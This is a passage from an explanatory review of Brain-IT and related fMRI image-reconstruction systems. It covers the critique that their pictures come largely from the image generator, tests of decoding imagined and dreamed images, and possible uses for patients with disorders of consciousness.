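Other researchers want to do without data from the new person altogether. ZEBRA, from the same group as NEURONS++, trains on seven NSD participants and reconstructs pictures from the eighth person's scans with no adaptation. It splits the features E of a scan into a part shared by everyone and a personal remainder:

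E(personal) = E − E(shared)

During training, another network uses the shared part to predict whose scan it was. The features change until these predictions fail, which removes information about the individual. Other training losses keep the information about the picture.

ZEBRA's average pixel correlation is 0.131, more than double the 0.057 that Wang and colleagues got from NeuroPictor without adaptation, but far below the 0.331 that Brain-IT reaches with an hour of scans. Wang and colleagues describe ZEBRA as comparable to fully trained systems on several measures, including SSIM, where it matches NeuroPictor's 0.375. The SSIM match is weak evidence for this because SSIM hardly changes with the amount of training data.

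Takagi and Nishimoto's linear system from 2023, one of the first decoders based on Stable Diffusion, had a pixel correlation of 0.246 after training on each person's full data. ZEBRA is less accurate on this measure when it decodes scans from people it was not trained on. In January 2026, *The Pictorial Cortex* introduced another system that needs no training data from a new person.

Other systems need example scans but no retraining. BrainCoDec, described in *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026), takes a new person's responses to some photographs as input and uses them to decode that person's other scans. With 200 photographs and 4,000 voxels, it was roughly as accurate as with about 9,000 photographs and every voxel in the higher visual areas. The test was to pick the right photograph from a set, as in Kay's work, so its scores can't be compared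 with Brain-IT's reconstruction scores.

The same is true of BRAID-fMRI, but it was tested across several datasets, unlike Brain-IT in its published tests. Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026), in *Many Brains, One Geometry*, trained this decoder on eight datasets with different scanners, tasks and pictures. They also trained versions that excluded one dataset, then tested them on the people in it. As they added more of the other datasets to the training, accuracy on the excluded one improved in all seven cases, by between 11% and 92% of its starting value, with the largest improvement on the NSD. Adding datasets increased both the variety and the amount of training data, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the improvement.

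## How much of the picture comes from the brain, and how much from the image generator?

Nobody appears to have measured how much of a Brain-IT picture comes from the scan. A diffusion model can produce a convincing photograph even when the guidance is weak, so a viewer can't tell which parts came from the scan and which from the generator. High scores don't show this either, because the NSD's test photographs closely resemble its training photographs. A decoder could score well by recognising from the scan that someone had seen a giraffe and leaving the generator to draw a typical one.

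Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) set out this objection in detail in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*. Most of them work with Yukiyasu Kamitani in Kyoto. They examined two diffusion-based systems from 2023, Takagi and Nishimoto's and Brain-Diffuser, and concluded that the pictures were largely a mixture of classification and hallucination. In other words, the decoder sorts a scan into a category from its training data, and the generator invents a plausible picture to match.

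They use Bayes' rule to explain why such pictures persuade people:

P(faithful | realistic) = P(realistic | faithful) × P(faithful) / P(realistic)

Suppose a fifth of a system's pictures are faithful to the photograph, and all of those look realistic. If only 5% of the unfaithful pictures look realistic, as might happen with an older generator, a realistic picture has an 83% chance of being faithful. If 95% of the unfaithful pictures look realistic, the chance falls to 21%.

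### Similar photographs in training and testing

Shirakawa and colleagues converted the COCO captions of the NSD's photographs to CLIP features and plotted them so that similar captions lay close together. They found about 40 clusters, which they could describe with single words such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell mostly into the same clusters as the training photographs. Using DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look, they also found training photographs that matched test photographs in both layout and content.

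As an example of the overlap, Kim and colleagues found giraffes in 44 of the 1,000 test photographs and in 222 of the 9,000 that only participant 1 saw.

If a decoder depends on such matches, it should fail without them. Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time, such as skiing, from participant 1's training data. They trained a linear model to predict CLIP features and tested it on scans from the missing cluster. Then they checked which cluster's average the predicted features resembled most. For many clusters, the model never identified the correct one. A control model did much better when its training set was equally small but still included the cluster. Yet predictions that failed this test often scored above 50% on two-way identification.

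In another test, which used the full training set, the researchers compared each set of predicted features with the true features of the test photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. The test photograph was almost never the best match for the predicted CLIP features, but it was moderately often the best match for predicted features from the middle layers of VGG. Brain-IT predicts both kinds of feature, so this result raises doubts mainly about its semantic branch.

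### Unfamiliar pictures and shuffled scans

Shirakawa and colleagues also tried the two systems on Deeprecon, a dataset collected for Guohua Shen's 2019 reconstruction study. Its training set has 1,200 photographs, and its test set has 50 photographs from other categories and 40 artificial images, including simple shapes. Both systems again produced realistic pictures, but they resembled the originals much less than on the NSD. Even a plain geometric shape was reconstructed as a realistic image that looked quite different. Shen's method gave faithful results on both datasets.

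That comparison isn't neutral, because Kamitani helped develop Shen's method and the group had collected Deeprecon for it. Deeprecon also has less than a seventh as many training photographs per person as the NSD, so a lack of data may explain part of the drop. The test with missing clusters is better evidence, because its control had the same amount of data.

The choice of examples was also a problem. Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five pictures per scan and shown the one most similar to the true photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after independently shuffling each voxel's responses among the test photographs, so that the data no longer contained information about any particular picture. Picking the best of five still produced convincing examples.

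This can happen because the selection uses the true photograph. If a generator's pictures fell evenly into 40 categories, a random picture would have the right category one time in 40, but at least one of five would have it 12% of the time. Over 1,000 test photographs, that gives about 120 apparent successes. Takagi and Nishimoto later switched to showing three of the five pictures at random. Brain-Diffuser's developers didn't select pictures this way, and Beliy and colleagues describe no such selection for Brain-IT.

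### Why predictions stay close to the training data

Shirakawa and colleagues trace the failures partly to a property of linear regression. When a linear model predicts every feature from the same voxels, the result is always a weighted sum of the training photographs' features:

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here y₁ to y_N are the feature lists of the N training photographs. A new scan can change only the weights m.

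Suppose there are two features, "animal" and "grass", and every animal in the training photographs stands on grass. The photographs might have the features (1, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 0). Any weighted sum of these is a pair of equal numbers, so if the viewed image is a dog in the snow, (1, 0), the closest the model can get is (0.5, 0.5), however clear the scan is. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse".

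Finding the closest possible prediction in this example took no brain data. In *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, Otsuka (2025) introduced a diagnostic that estimates, again without brain data, how much the collapse limits reconstruction. Otsuka also worked out when predicting features from a small selection of voxels helps. If different features depend on different voxels, the weighted-sum restriction no longer applies. Shen's method selects voxels in this way.

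Brain-IT isn't a linear model, so the proof doesn't cover it. Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that flexible networks may be more prone to the problem because they fit their training data more closely, but their simulations used only linear models.

The same simulations suggest that training on more varied pictures would remedy this. With the amount of training data fixed, a model trained on a few clusters never recognised a new one, while a model trained on many recognised new clusters as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. A dataset therefore doesn't need an example of everything a person might see.

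### How few numbers from the brain a generator needs

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much brain data a system uses by limiting how much it receives. They trained a linear layer to reduce about 14,000 voxels to a short list of numbers, and the rest of the system worked only from that list. With 50 numbers, Brain-Diffuser reached 89% of its usual score on pixel correlation, 95% on CLIP similarity, 100% on SSIM and 75% on DreamSim. The 50 numbers were partly redundant and amounted to about 16 dimensions, compared with an average of 2,257 for the scans.

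The researchers also trained the system on random numbers instead of scans, to find the score it could get without brain data. To find the highest score the generator could reach, they gave it the photographs' true features. For Brain-Diffuser, SSIM rose from about 0.15 with random numbers to 0.30 with true features, and CLIP similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.88. Random numbers alone therefore gave half the highest SSIM this generator allows, so a large part of a result such as "95% of the usual score" has nothing to do with the scan.

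A decoder with a narrow bottleneck could still do more than recognise categories. Sixteen numbers with four distinguishable levels each allow more than four billion combinations (4¹⁶). The linear layer can also combine information from thousands of voxels into each number. The experiment is stronger evidence about fine detail, much of which Mayo and colleagues attribute to the diffusion model's training.

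### Later tests

Kim and colleagues' experiment with Brain-IT, run without its predicted scans, comes closest to testing the critique on this method. They removed a category of object from one participant's training photographs. Each cell below gives the score with the category in that participant's training data, then the score without it. All the test photographs contain the category.

| System | Picture contains an object from the category | Two-way identification, CLIP | Pixel correlation |
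|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 58.4% → 18.9% | 91.7% → 82.5% | 0.245 → 0.221 |
| MindEye2 | 66.2% → 24.2% | 93.0% → 83.5% | 0.255 → 0.217 |
| Brain-IT | 67.2% → 49.0% | 95.0% → 91.9% | 0.337 → 0.321 |

The results for Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 support the critique. When the participant's training data includes no images of animals, for instance, these models seldom produce an animal of any kind. Brain-IT does much better, but it also learned from scans of the other seven participants viewing the missing category. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Brain-IT can reconstruct a kind of object that nobody in its training data looked at.

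Having fewer photographs doesn't explain these losses. Kim and colleagues trained a decoder with MindEye2's design on participant 1 alone, and its pictures reproduced the right animal 46.2% of the time. This fell to 1.5% when they removed all 1,934 animal photographs from the training data, but was 45.6% when they removed 1,934 other photographs instead. The decoder trained without animal photographs still scored 71.8% on two-way identification with CLIP for the same test photographs.

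Kim and colleagues' partial remedy is to use predicted scans for photographs of the missing category. This recovered 41% of the lost ability to reproduce the right object, even when the encoder had no real scans of that category from anyone.

Some older evidence from artificial pictures favours Irani's group. The survey *Natural Image Reconstruction from fMRI using Deep Learning* (2021) tested the group's 2019 system on the shapes and letters from Shen's study. The system had learned only from photographs and had no diffusion model. It reconstructed the shapes successfully, as did the other methods in the test, and scored best on four low-level measures.

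More recent systems have faced similar tests. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) evaluated NeuroAdapter, a diffusion-based decoder, on the NSD, Deeprecon, and NSD-Imagery. NSD-Imagery is an extension of the NSD for which the same eight participants viewed and imagined pictures, including simple geometric patterns. To compare decoders on this dataset, *NSD-Imagery* (Kneeland, 2025) calculated scores across ten reconstructions from each decoder, which avoids picking the best one.

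### How far Brain-IT escapes the critique

Shirakawa and colleagues calculated what a decoder would score on two-way identification if it could recognise only the category of a photograph. With k equally common categories, and a probability q of beating a photograph from another category, the score is

score = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

With two categories and perfect recognition (q = 1), a method that recovers only the category would get an expected two-way score of 75%. With 40 categories it would get 98.8%, which is higher than Brain-IT's 96.4% with CLIP. So we can't tell from Brain-IT's two-way score whether it gets more than the category from a scan.

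The stricter test, in which the right photograph has to rank first of 1,000, is more helpful. A decoder that could only narrow the choice to a category of 25 photographs would succeed about one time in 25, or 4%. Brain-IT succeeded 39.3% of the time with participant 1, and MindEye2 23.8%, so both must be getting much more from the scans than the category.

Brain-IT could still be producing near-copies of training photographs. A picture based on a very similar training photograph could easily resemble the right test photograph more than the other 999. Shirakawa and colleagues had included training photographs among the candidates, but Beliy and colleagues didn't. Brain-IT can draw on about 70,000 training photographs that the participants viewed and 120,000 more from COCO. Shirakawa and colleagues also warn that ready-made models such as CLIP may have trained on COCO's pictures, possibly including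 the test photographs. If Brain-IT does produce near-copies, it would still need detailed information from the scan to find a close match among so many photographs, but it would fail on a picture that had no close match.

The low-level branch is the best reason to think that Brain-IT does more than this. It reaches a pixel correlation of 0.438 without a diffusion model, and it predicts VGG features, which did better than CLIP features in Shirakawa and colleagues' identification test. It also resembles Shen's method, which worked on Deeprecon. Still, it learned from NSD photographs, many of which have similar layouts, such as sky at the top or a surfer in the middle of a wave. Some of its pixel correlation may come from learning them.

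Brain-IT's semantic branch avoids one weakness of the older systems, because its generator returns a nearly identical picture when given a photograph's true CLIP features. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave true CLIP features to Brain-Diffuser's generator, the picture was still far from the original, so better decoding of those features could not have fixed the problem.

Brain-IT therefore escapes part of the critique, but Beliy and colleagues tested it only within the NSD, where the problem of similar photographs is worst documented. (ICLR publishes referees' reports and authors' answers on the website OpenReview, where readers can look up the objections raised before the paper's acceptance.)

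### When the content and the layout disagree

In the failures that Beliy and colleagues show in their appendix, either the content is roughly right and the layout is wrong, or the layout is roughly right and the content is wrong. They don't report how often each kind of failure happens.

If the coarse picture is poor but the semantic features are good, the diffusion model may draw the right sort of object in the wrong place or colour. It can also turn a brown shape into the wrong animal if the semantic features are wrong, even when the coarse picture is good and the shape is correctly placed. This second error would be harder to spot without the original image, because the result may look like a good photograph.

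Comparing the two branches' pictures could help reveal errors. The branches predict different features from the same scan, so a strong disagreement between the coarse picture and the semantic branch's picture would suggest that at least one is wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the pictures are right, because both branches were trained on the same photographs and could make the same mistake.

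Beliy and colleagues suggest that the failures may partly reflect the limits of fMRI. They also propose trying features that describe images more fully. How much such features would help depends on whether the scan contains the missing information.

### Experiments that would separate decoding from guessing

NSD-Imagery makes one useful test fairly easy, because its participants are the people whose scans Brain-IT already trains on and the pictures they viewed include simple geometric patterns. If Brain-IT's coarse picture showed a cross and the finished one showed a road sign, the shape would have come from the scan and the generator would have turned it into a sign. If even the coarse picture looked like a typical COCO scene, the low-level branch would be relying on its training photographs too. Letters, or new pictures that have never been on the internet, would also work.

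Researchers could also remove a whole category, such as animals, from all eight participants' data, the encoder's training data and the 120,000 extra photographs. CLIP and the diffusion model would still have been trained on pictures of animals, but Brain-IT would have no examples of how the brain responds to them. Each retraining of Brain-IT would take about 60 chip-hours, plus the time to train the encoder, so this would be practical for a few categories.

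Swapping scans would show how much Brain-IT decodes beyond the category. A researcher could take scans recorded while someone viewed two giraffe photographs, and score each reconstruction against the other photograph. If the scores were almost as high as with the correct photograph, Brain-IT would be getting little more than "giraffe" from the scan, while a large drop would mean that it had also decoded details of the particular photograph. Swapping scans between unrelated photographs, or fully shuffling them, would show what a typical-looking picture scores by chance. This baseline would be especially useful for SSIM, which can be fairly high without any brain data.

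Reconstructing the same scan many times with different random noise would also help. If a dog's collar is red in one picture and missing in the next, that detail comes from the generator. A detail that appears every time could come from the scan or from the generator's tendency to add it, so this test is better at exposing invented details than at confirming accurate ones. Mayo and colleagues' bottleneck test would complement it by showing how many brain-derived numbers Brain-IT needs before its scores stop rising.

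Researchers could use a different scanner to test whether Brain-IT depends on the NSD's unusually clear signals. They would have to show people both NSD photographs and unfamiliar images to separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of new pictures. If Brain-IT did well on the NSD photographs and badly on the others, the scanner would not be the main problem.

Finally, researchers could compare Brain-IT's results with the limit set by noise. Allen and colleagues' figure of 36% for a typical voxel, after averaging three viewings, implies that the photograph explains only about 16% of the variation in a single viewing and would explain about 63% in an average of nine. Scotti and colleagues average the repeated scans of each test photograph, so published scores for MindEye2 already benefit from repetition. Researchers could run Brain-IT on one, two and three viewings to see how accuracy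 changes. A steep rise would mean that noise is limiting accuracy and more viewings should help, while a plateau would mean that the limit lies in the decoder or in what fMRI can record.

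## Could it show what a person imagines or dreams?

In every published test of Brain-IT, participants were looking at the pictures while the scanner recorded their responses. Beliy and colleagues mention mental imagery and dreams in their paper only as subjects that image reconstruction might help researchers study.

According to *AI“读心”新突破* (2026), an article from the Chinese news agency 财联社, Irani considers video especially hard to decode and counts dreams as a kind of video. The picture changes dozens of times a second, while one fMRI scan takes about two seconds. Irani thinks reading dreams may become possible if researchers overcome all the obstacles. The lab is now working on decoding what people hear and plans to move on to video. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published a version of Brain-IT for either.

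Even when someone holds a single imagined picture in mind for several seconds, it is much harder to reconstruct than a photograph they are looking at, so speed isn't the only obstacle.

### How imagining differs from seeing

During viewing, activity spreads from the early visual areas to the higher ones, while during imagination it starts in the higher areas and travels back. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to decode mental images, concludes that imagining and seeing produce similar activity in the areas that reflect content, but that the similarity is weak in the early areas, which hold most of the detail and layout. Imagination also produces a weaker signal overall, and voxels in the early areas respond to larger parts of the visual field than they do during viewing.

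Zhang and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Leila Reddy and colleagues had participants view or imagine objects from four categories, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A classifier was right 67% of the time when trained and tested on viewing, and 50% when trained and tested on imagining. Classifiers trained on one and tested on the other scored 47% and 52%, so what they learned carried over well. In the early visual areas, however, only the classifier trained and tested on viewing did better than chance.

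The early visual areas are also active during imagination. In a 2015 study by Thomas Naselaris and colleagues, people recalled artworks they had memorised. An encoder trained on brain activity during viewing could identify the recalled artwork among a large set of random photographs well above chance, even using activity from the earliest visual areas alone.

It matters for decoding whether imagination produces a fainter version of the same activity or a different pattern. Zhang and colleagues write a voxel's response roughly as

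response = gain × code(picture) + noise

Suppose the gain is 1 for viewing and 0.3 for imagining, and the code stays the same. A voxel that responds to a vertical edge with 2.0 during viewing would respond with 0.6 during imagining. Dividing by 0.3 restores the 2.0 but also makes the noise more than three times as large. If the code changes, rescaling won't help, and a decoder has to learn the new code from scans of people imagining things.

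Zhang and colleagues think the evidence points to a changed code in the early areas, while a lower gain could be enough to explain the results elsewhere. Part of their evidence comes from people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will. When these people tried to imagine something, a classifier could identify it from activity in the first visual area, but a classifier trained on their viewing could not. Researchers could test the two explanations directly with existing data by adjusting only the gains of a decoder trained on viewing, completely refitting a second copy, and checking which predicts new imagery better.

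*Seeing the imagined* (2026) addresses the same problem by training a conversion from imagery scans to the inputs that DynaDiff, a decoder of seen pictures, uses. It leaves the rest of DynaDiff unchanged.

### Decoders trained on seen pictures

The main test of this kind uses NSD-Imagery, which Kneeland and colleagues published in 2025. Before the scans, the participants memorised 18 items, each paired with a letter. Six were simple shapes (four bars at different angles and two crosses), six were complex pictures (five NSD photographs and a painting), and six were words such as "banana" or "stripes". In the imagery trials, a letter appeared on the screen and the participant had three seconds to imagine the matching item. Each item came up 16 times.

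The researchers took five decoders trained on the NSD's ordinary scans and applied them without further training. They showed 500 people online a true picture and two reconstructions by the same decoder, one from the right scans and one from the scans for another item of the same type. The raters chose the reconstruction that looked more like the true picture, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. This design addresses part of the doubt about image generators, because the generator shaped both reconstructions equally.

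In 2026, Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, added a decoder designed for imagery, though it too trains only on scans of people viewing pictures. These are the scores for the pictures that participants both saw and imagined:

| Decoder | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Complex, seen | Complex, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
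| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| Guohua Shen's method | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% |

The fifth decoder from the 2025 test, Takagi and Nishimoto's, did no better than guessing on seen or imagined pictures.

MindEye2 was the best of these at reconstructing complex pictures that people saw and the worst at reconstructing the ones they imagined. It did no better than chance on imagined shapes. Brain-Diffuser, an older and simpler system, had a much smaller drop in performance from seen to imagined pictures. A good score on seen pictures is therefore weak evidence that a decoder will do well with imagined ones.

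Zhang and colleagues report that scores drop by 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points from seen to imagined pictures. But their averages for imagined pictures include the six words, which have no score for seen pictures. For the twelve shapes and complex pictures alone, the drops are 4.7 points for Brain-Diffuser, 5.7 for MIRAGE, 6.1 for Shen's method, 7.7 for MindEye and 25.5 for MindEye2.

Even 83% is modest in this test, because the wrong reconstruction came from one of only five other pictures, and a decoder could often succeed by getting one broad feature right, such as water or food. The decoders also worked from averages over repeated trials. Pixel correlation, which doesn't depend on the other pictures, was only 0.104 for MIRAGE's imagined pictures, compared with 0.221 for the seen ones. The example pictures in both papers look better because the researchers chose each decoder's best results.

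### What this suggests about Brain-IT

Nobody appears to have published a test of Brain-IT on NSD-Imagery. MindEye2 did poorly on it, and Brain-IT may too, because both guide the same image generator with the same CLIP features, over 400,000 numbers per picture. Kneeland observed that decoders tend to predict these features poorly from mental imagery.

The experiments with MIRAGE support this. MIRAGE describes the image with a single list of 768 numbers, plus features of a text caption. When Kneeland and colleagues replaced these with MindEye2's features, the reconstructions of imagined pictures got worse. They also got worse when neural networks from MindEye or MindEye2 replaced MIRAGE's simple linear model. The researchers think complex networks fit the peculiarities of the viewing scans too closely, which does more damage when the signal is faint.

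Brain-IT's low-level branch could help it reconstruct imagined pictures. MIRAGE has a part with a similar purpose, and the researchers found that it supplied much of the structure in reconstructions of imagined pictures. Shen's method, which resembles Brain-IT's low-level branch, had the highest pixel correlation of any method tested on imagined pictures, at 0.108, about half its score for seen ones.

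Kneeland also argues that better decoders of seen pictures will probably be better at decoding imagined ones, because pictures that decoders reconstruct well from viewing tend to reconstruct well from imagery. But the correlations behind this are only 0.13 to 0.22, depending on the decoder, and MindEye2 is a clear exception. Running Brain-IT on the benchmark would show how well it reconstructs imagined pictures.

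### Imagining something new

Participants in NSD-Imagery recalled pictures they had studied, so researchers can score a reconstruction by comparing it with the original picture. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this kind of recall from keeping a picture in mind just after it disappears, and from inventing a picture to fit a word or description. Dreaming is closer to inventing a picture than to recalling one. In their review, every reconstruction that researchers had scored against an image was of a memorised picture.

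The six words in NSD-Imagery partly test whether invented images can be reconstructed. Raters compared the reconstructions with the word and chose the right one 77.7% of the time for MIRAGE and 55.7% for MindEye2. This only tests whether the picture fits the word, so the cat that MIRAGE produced for "mammal" would count as a success even if the participant had imagined a horse.

In November 2026, *AVID* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger dataset. Nine people lay in a 5-tesla scanner with their eyes closed and listened to descriptions in Mandarin. They had eight seconds to hear each description and imagine the scene, followed by a four-second break. There were 800 descriptions of everyday scenes and 400 simple ones that specified things like colour, number and position. Participants heard each description twice. The dataset comes to 20,000 trials and about 67 hours, which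 is enough to train a decoder on imagery itself.

Shen and colleagues tried four existing designs, including MindEye2's, and describe the results as limited. The best reconstructions showed recognisably the right kind of scene. The researchers compared each reconstruction with the description and, separately, with the photograph it described. They consider the description the better test, since a participant who hears about a dog on a beach can't know what the dog in the photograph looked like.

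It is also unclear how much of the decodable signal is visual. Early visual areas make up only about 5% of the brain locations that Shen and colleagues selected for responding consistently. They removed locations that respond to speech sounds, but many of the rest are in areas that process language. A decoder could therefore recover the meaning of the sentence without recovering anything about the picture in the participant's mind. Asking people to imagine the same scene from a spoken description on one day and from a sketch on another would help separate the two.

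### Describing a memory in words

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) decoded brain scans into sentences describing video clips, instead of into pictures. Six people watched clips in the scanner and, in separate trials, recalled clips. A language model converted captions written by other people into semantic features. Horikawa trained linear models to predict these features from scans of people watching the clips, then applied the models to scans for new clips.

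To turn the predicted features into a sentence, the program starts from a meaningless placeholder and improves it over 100 rounds:

1. It hides some words in the current candidates or inserts gaps between words.
2. A second language model fills the gaps with words that suit the context.
3. The program computes the features of every new candidate, compares them with the features predicted from the scan, and keeps the closest.

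For clips that people watched, the finished sentence could be used to identify the right clip from 100 about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Word order also carried information, because the sentences matched the clips less well when only the nouns were shuffled, which might turn "a bird eats a snake" into "a snake eats a bird".

A language model can invent a plausible sentence, much as an image generator can invent a plausible picture. Horikawa checked for this by training the linear models on captions with shuffled words. The program then produced jumbled sentences, even though the second language model was unchanged. The structure of the normal sentences must therefore come at least partly from the predicted features.

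The models also described recalled clips, without any training on recall. Horikawa had to combine all the measurements from each viewing or recall, then average five repetitions, so the descriptions cover a clip as a whole and can't follow it from moment to moment.

When the signal is faint, a description in words works better than a picture. A sentence can describe an animal jumping without mentioning its colour, but an image generator has to give the animal a colour even if the scan holds no information about it.

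### Video from slow scans

Irani's group worked on video before Brain-IT. *A Penny for Your (visual) Thoughts* (Kupershmidt, Beliy and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed films that people had watched in a scanner. The films ran at 30 frames a second and the scanner took one measurement every two seconds, so each measurement covered 60 frames.

The researchers first trained an encoder to predict a scan from a two-second clip. They then trained a decoder to turn a scan into a frame, using both real scans and scans predicted by the encoder. For each predicted scan, the decoder had to recover the clip's middle frame, a method adapted from the group's 2019 system for photographs. Film offers far more material for this method than photographs do, because a two-second clip can start at almost any frame, and a ten-minute film has 18,000 frames but 300 scans. Extra clips from the training films helped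 more than clips from unrelated videos.

To get more than one frame per scan, Kupershmidt and colleagues trained another decoder on pairs of consecutive scans. It produces up to nine frames, spaced a quarter of a second apart, or eight times the rate of the scans. The researchers made the reconstructed sequence resemble the real one by using features from a separate network trained to tell whether a clip's frames were in the right order. This teaches the decoder how things usually move, so smooth movement in a reconstruction may come from other videos and not from the scan.

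A faster scanner would only partly solve the problem, because the blood response is slow too. A simple model of it is h(t) = t⁵e⁻ᵗ, with t in seconds. If brain activity rises and falls regularly once every T seconds, the fraction of that variation left in the blood signal is

1 / [1 + (2π/T)²]³

This is 75% for a 20-second cycle, 2.4% for a four-second cycle, and less than 0.1% for a two-second cycle. In practice, noise would hide the fastest changes no matter how often the scanner took measurements.

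Slow scans still capture some information about fast events. Certain voxels respond to movement in one direction and stay active while it lasts. A scan can therefore show that something was moving left, even if it can't show where the object was in each frame. Newer systems such as NEURONS++, from Wang and colleagues, also reconstruct video, but from scans of people watching it.

### What researchers have decoded from sleep

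The best-known study of dream content avoids most of the timing problem by trying to recover much less than a video. In *Neural decoding of visual imagery during sleep* (2013), Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues had three people sleep in an fMRI scanner while electrodes recorded their brain waves. When the brain waves showed that a person was falling asleep, the researchers woke them, asked what they had just been seeing, and let them go back to sleep. They repeated this until each person had given at least 200 reports of visual experiences.

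The researchers sorted the things people mentioned into categories, roughly 20 per person, such as cars or buildings. They then scanned the same people looking at photographs of these things while awake, and trained classifiers on those scans. The classifiers used the last few seconds of brain activity before an awakening to predict which of two categories the person had reported. On average they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

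This is good evidence that seeing something asleep and seeing it awake produce partly similar activity. A decoder trained on waking people, as Brain-IT is, could therefore in principle pick up something from a dream. But the classifiers chose between categories and produced no picture. A modern image generator given their answer would draw a convincing picture of a building, for example, but the category would be wrong in four cases out of ten. The experiment also covered only the images people see as they fall asleep, which may differ from the longer dreams that are common later in the night.

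Researchers also cannot ask a sleeper to repeat a dream, so a decoder would have to work with all of the noise in a single recording. Averaging the 16 trials available for each item in NSD-Imagery, by contrast, reduces random noise to a quarter.

### What a convincing test of dream reconstruction would need

Researchers should finish the decoder before collecting the dream data, and it should produce a fixed number of pictures for each awakening. If they could adjust it afterwards or choose the best of many pictures, they could make its output appear to match almost any dream.

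The dreamer should describe the dream before seeing any reconstruction. A description rarely covers layout or colour, so the dreamer could also make a sketch or choose the closest match from a large set of photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest both for imagined pictures. Neither would be an exact copy of the dream, and this limits what the test can measure. If d is a distance between images, then

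|d(reconstruction, sketch) − d(reconstruction, dream)| ≤ d(sketch, dream)

If a reconstruction is at a distance of 0.5 from the sketch, and the sketch is 0.4 from the dream, the reconstruction could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 from the dream. Nobody can measure the distance between the sketch and the dream, but asking people to sketch photographs from memory after a similar delay would give a rough estimate.

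People who don't know which reconstruction belongs to which dream should match the pictures to the dream reports. For each report, they would choose between the picture from that awakening and one from another awakening of the same person. This controls for images the generator tends to produce regardless of the scan and for anything the person dreams about often.

Some of the alternatives should come from dreams with similar content, as in the test of swapping scans between two giraffe photographs. Zhang and colleagues propose such swaps for imagery too. For example, a reconstruction of a dream about a street might have a similarity of 0.60 to the dreamer's sketch, compared with 0.58 using a scan from another dream about a street and 0.50 using a scan from a dream about something else. Of the 0.10 gained by using the right scan, 0.08 would then come from knowing that the dream involved a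 street, and only 0.02 would reflect this particular street.

The researchers should also include awakenings after which people report no dream. A decoder like Brain-IT produces a picture from any scan, so it needs a way to indicate that there was nothing to reconstruct.

Testing this would require waking people many times. If raters chose the right picture 60% of the time, which was the accuracy of the 2013 classifiers, researchers would need about 150 dreams for an 80% chance of showing that the result was better than guessing. Showing that the pictures also had the right layout or colours would probably take more dreams, because those details are weaker in mental imagery than the general content.

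## Could it help people who are paralysed or brain-injured?

Nobody appears to have tested Brain-IT on a patient. All its published results come from the eight healthy volunteers in the NSD. בליזובסקי (2026), in *חוקרי ויצמן משחזרים תמונות מפעילות מוחית*, an article on an Israeli science site, notes that the experiments were not a clinical test. The researchers and the press have still proposed two medical uses, each for a different group of patients.

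One possible use is to detect awareness in people who don't respond after a brain injury. According to Jeffay (2026), in *AI system that can ‘read your mind’ developed in Israel*, Brain-IT could eventually help doctors tell whether a patient is conscious after a severe stroke or head injury.

The other proposal, from the Weizmann team, is to help locked-in patients communicate. These people are aware but can barely move or speak, for example because of a stroke in the brainstem or late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Communication for locked-in patients is among the expected outcomes of the team's MindReading project, according to its description in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. According to the same description, the project needs only public datasets and no human participants, so tests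 on patients were not part of the plan.

### Finding hidden awareness with fMRI

A patient in a coma can't be woken. A patient in a vegetative state has their eyes open at times but shows no sign of awareness, while a minimally conscious patient shows some signs, perhaps only now and then. Doctors usually look for these signs at the bedside by asking the patient to move a hand or follow an object with their eyes, but this can miss someone who is aware and unable to move.

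Adrian Owen and colleagues found such a person in 2006. They scanned a 23-year-old woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative after a road accident. A brain area involved in planning movement became active when they asked her to imagine playing tennis, and areas involved in navigation became active when they asked her to imagine walking through her home. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns. Critics objected that hearing the word "tennis" might trigger the activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted about half a minute, until they told her to rest, whereas an automatic response to a word fades quickly.

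In *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti, Owen and others tried the two tasks on 54 patients. Five could change their brain activity on request. Further bedside testing found some sign of awareness in three of them but none in the other two. One patient, with whom nobody managed to communicate at the bedside, also answered yes-or-no questions in the scanner by imagining tennis for one answer and the house for the other. Each question took about five minutes because the patient had to repeat the imagery several times.

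The largest study is by Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. They pooled data from 353 patients at six centres, who had been given command tasks during fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. These are the results by bedside diagnosis:

| Bedside diagnosis | Patients | Followed commands on fMRI or EEG |
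|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, not following commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, following commands | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

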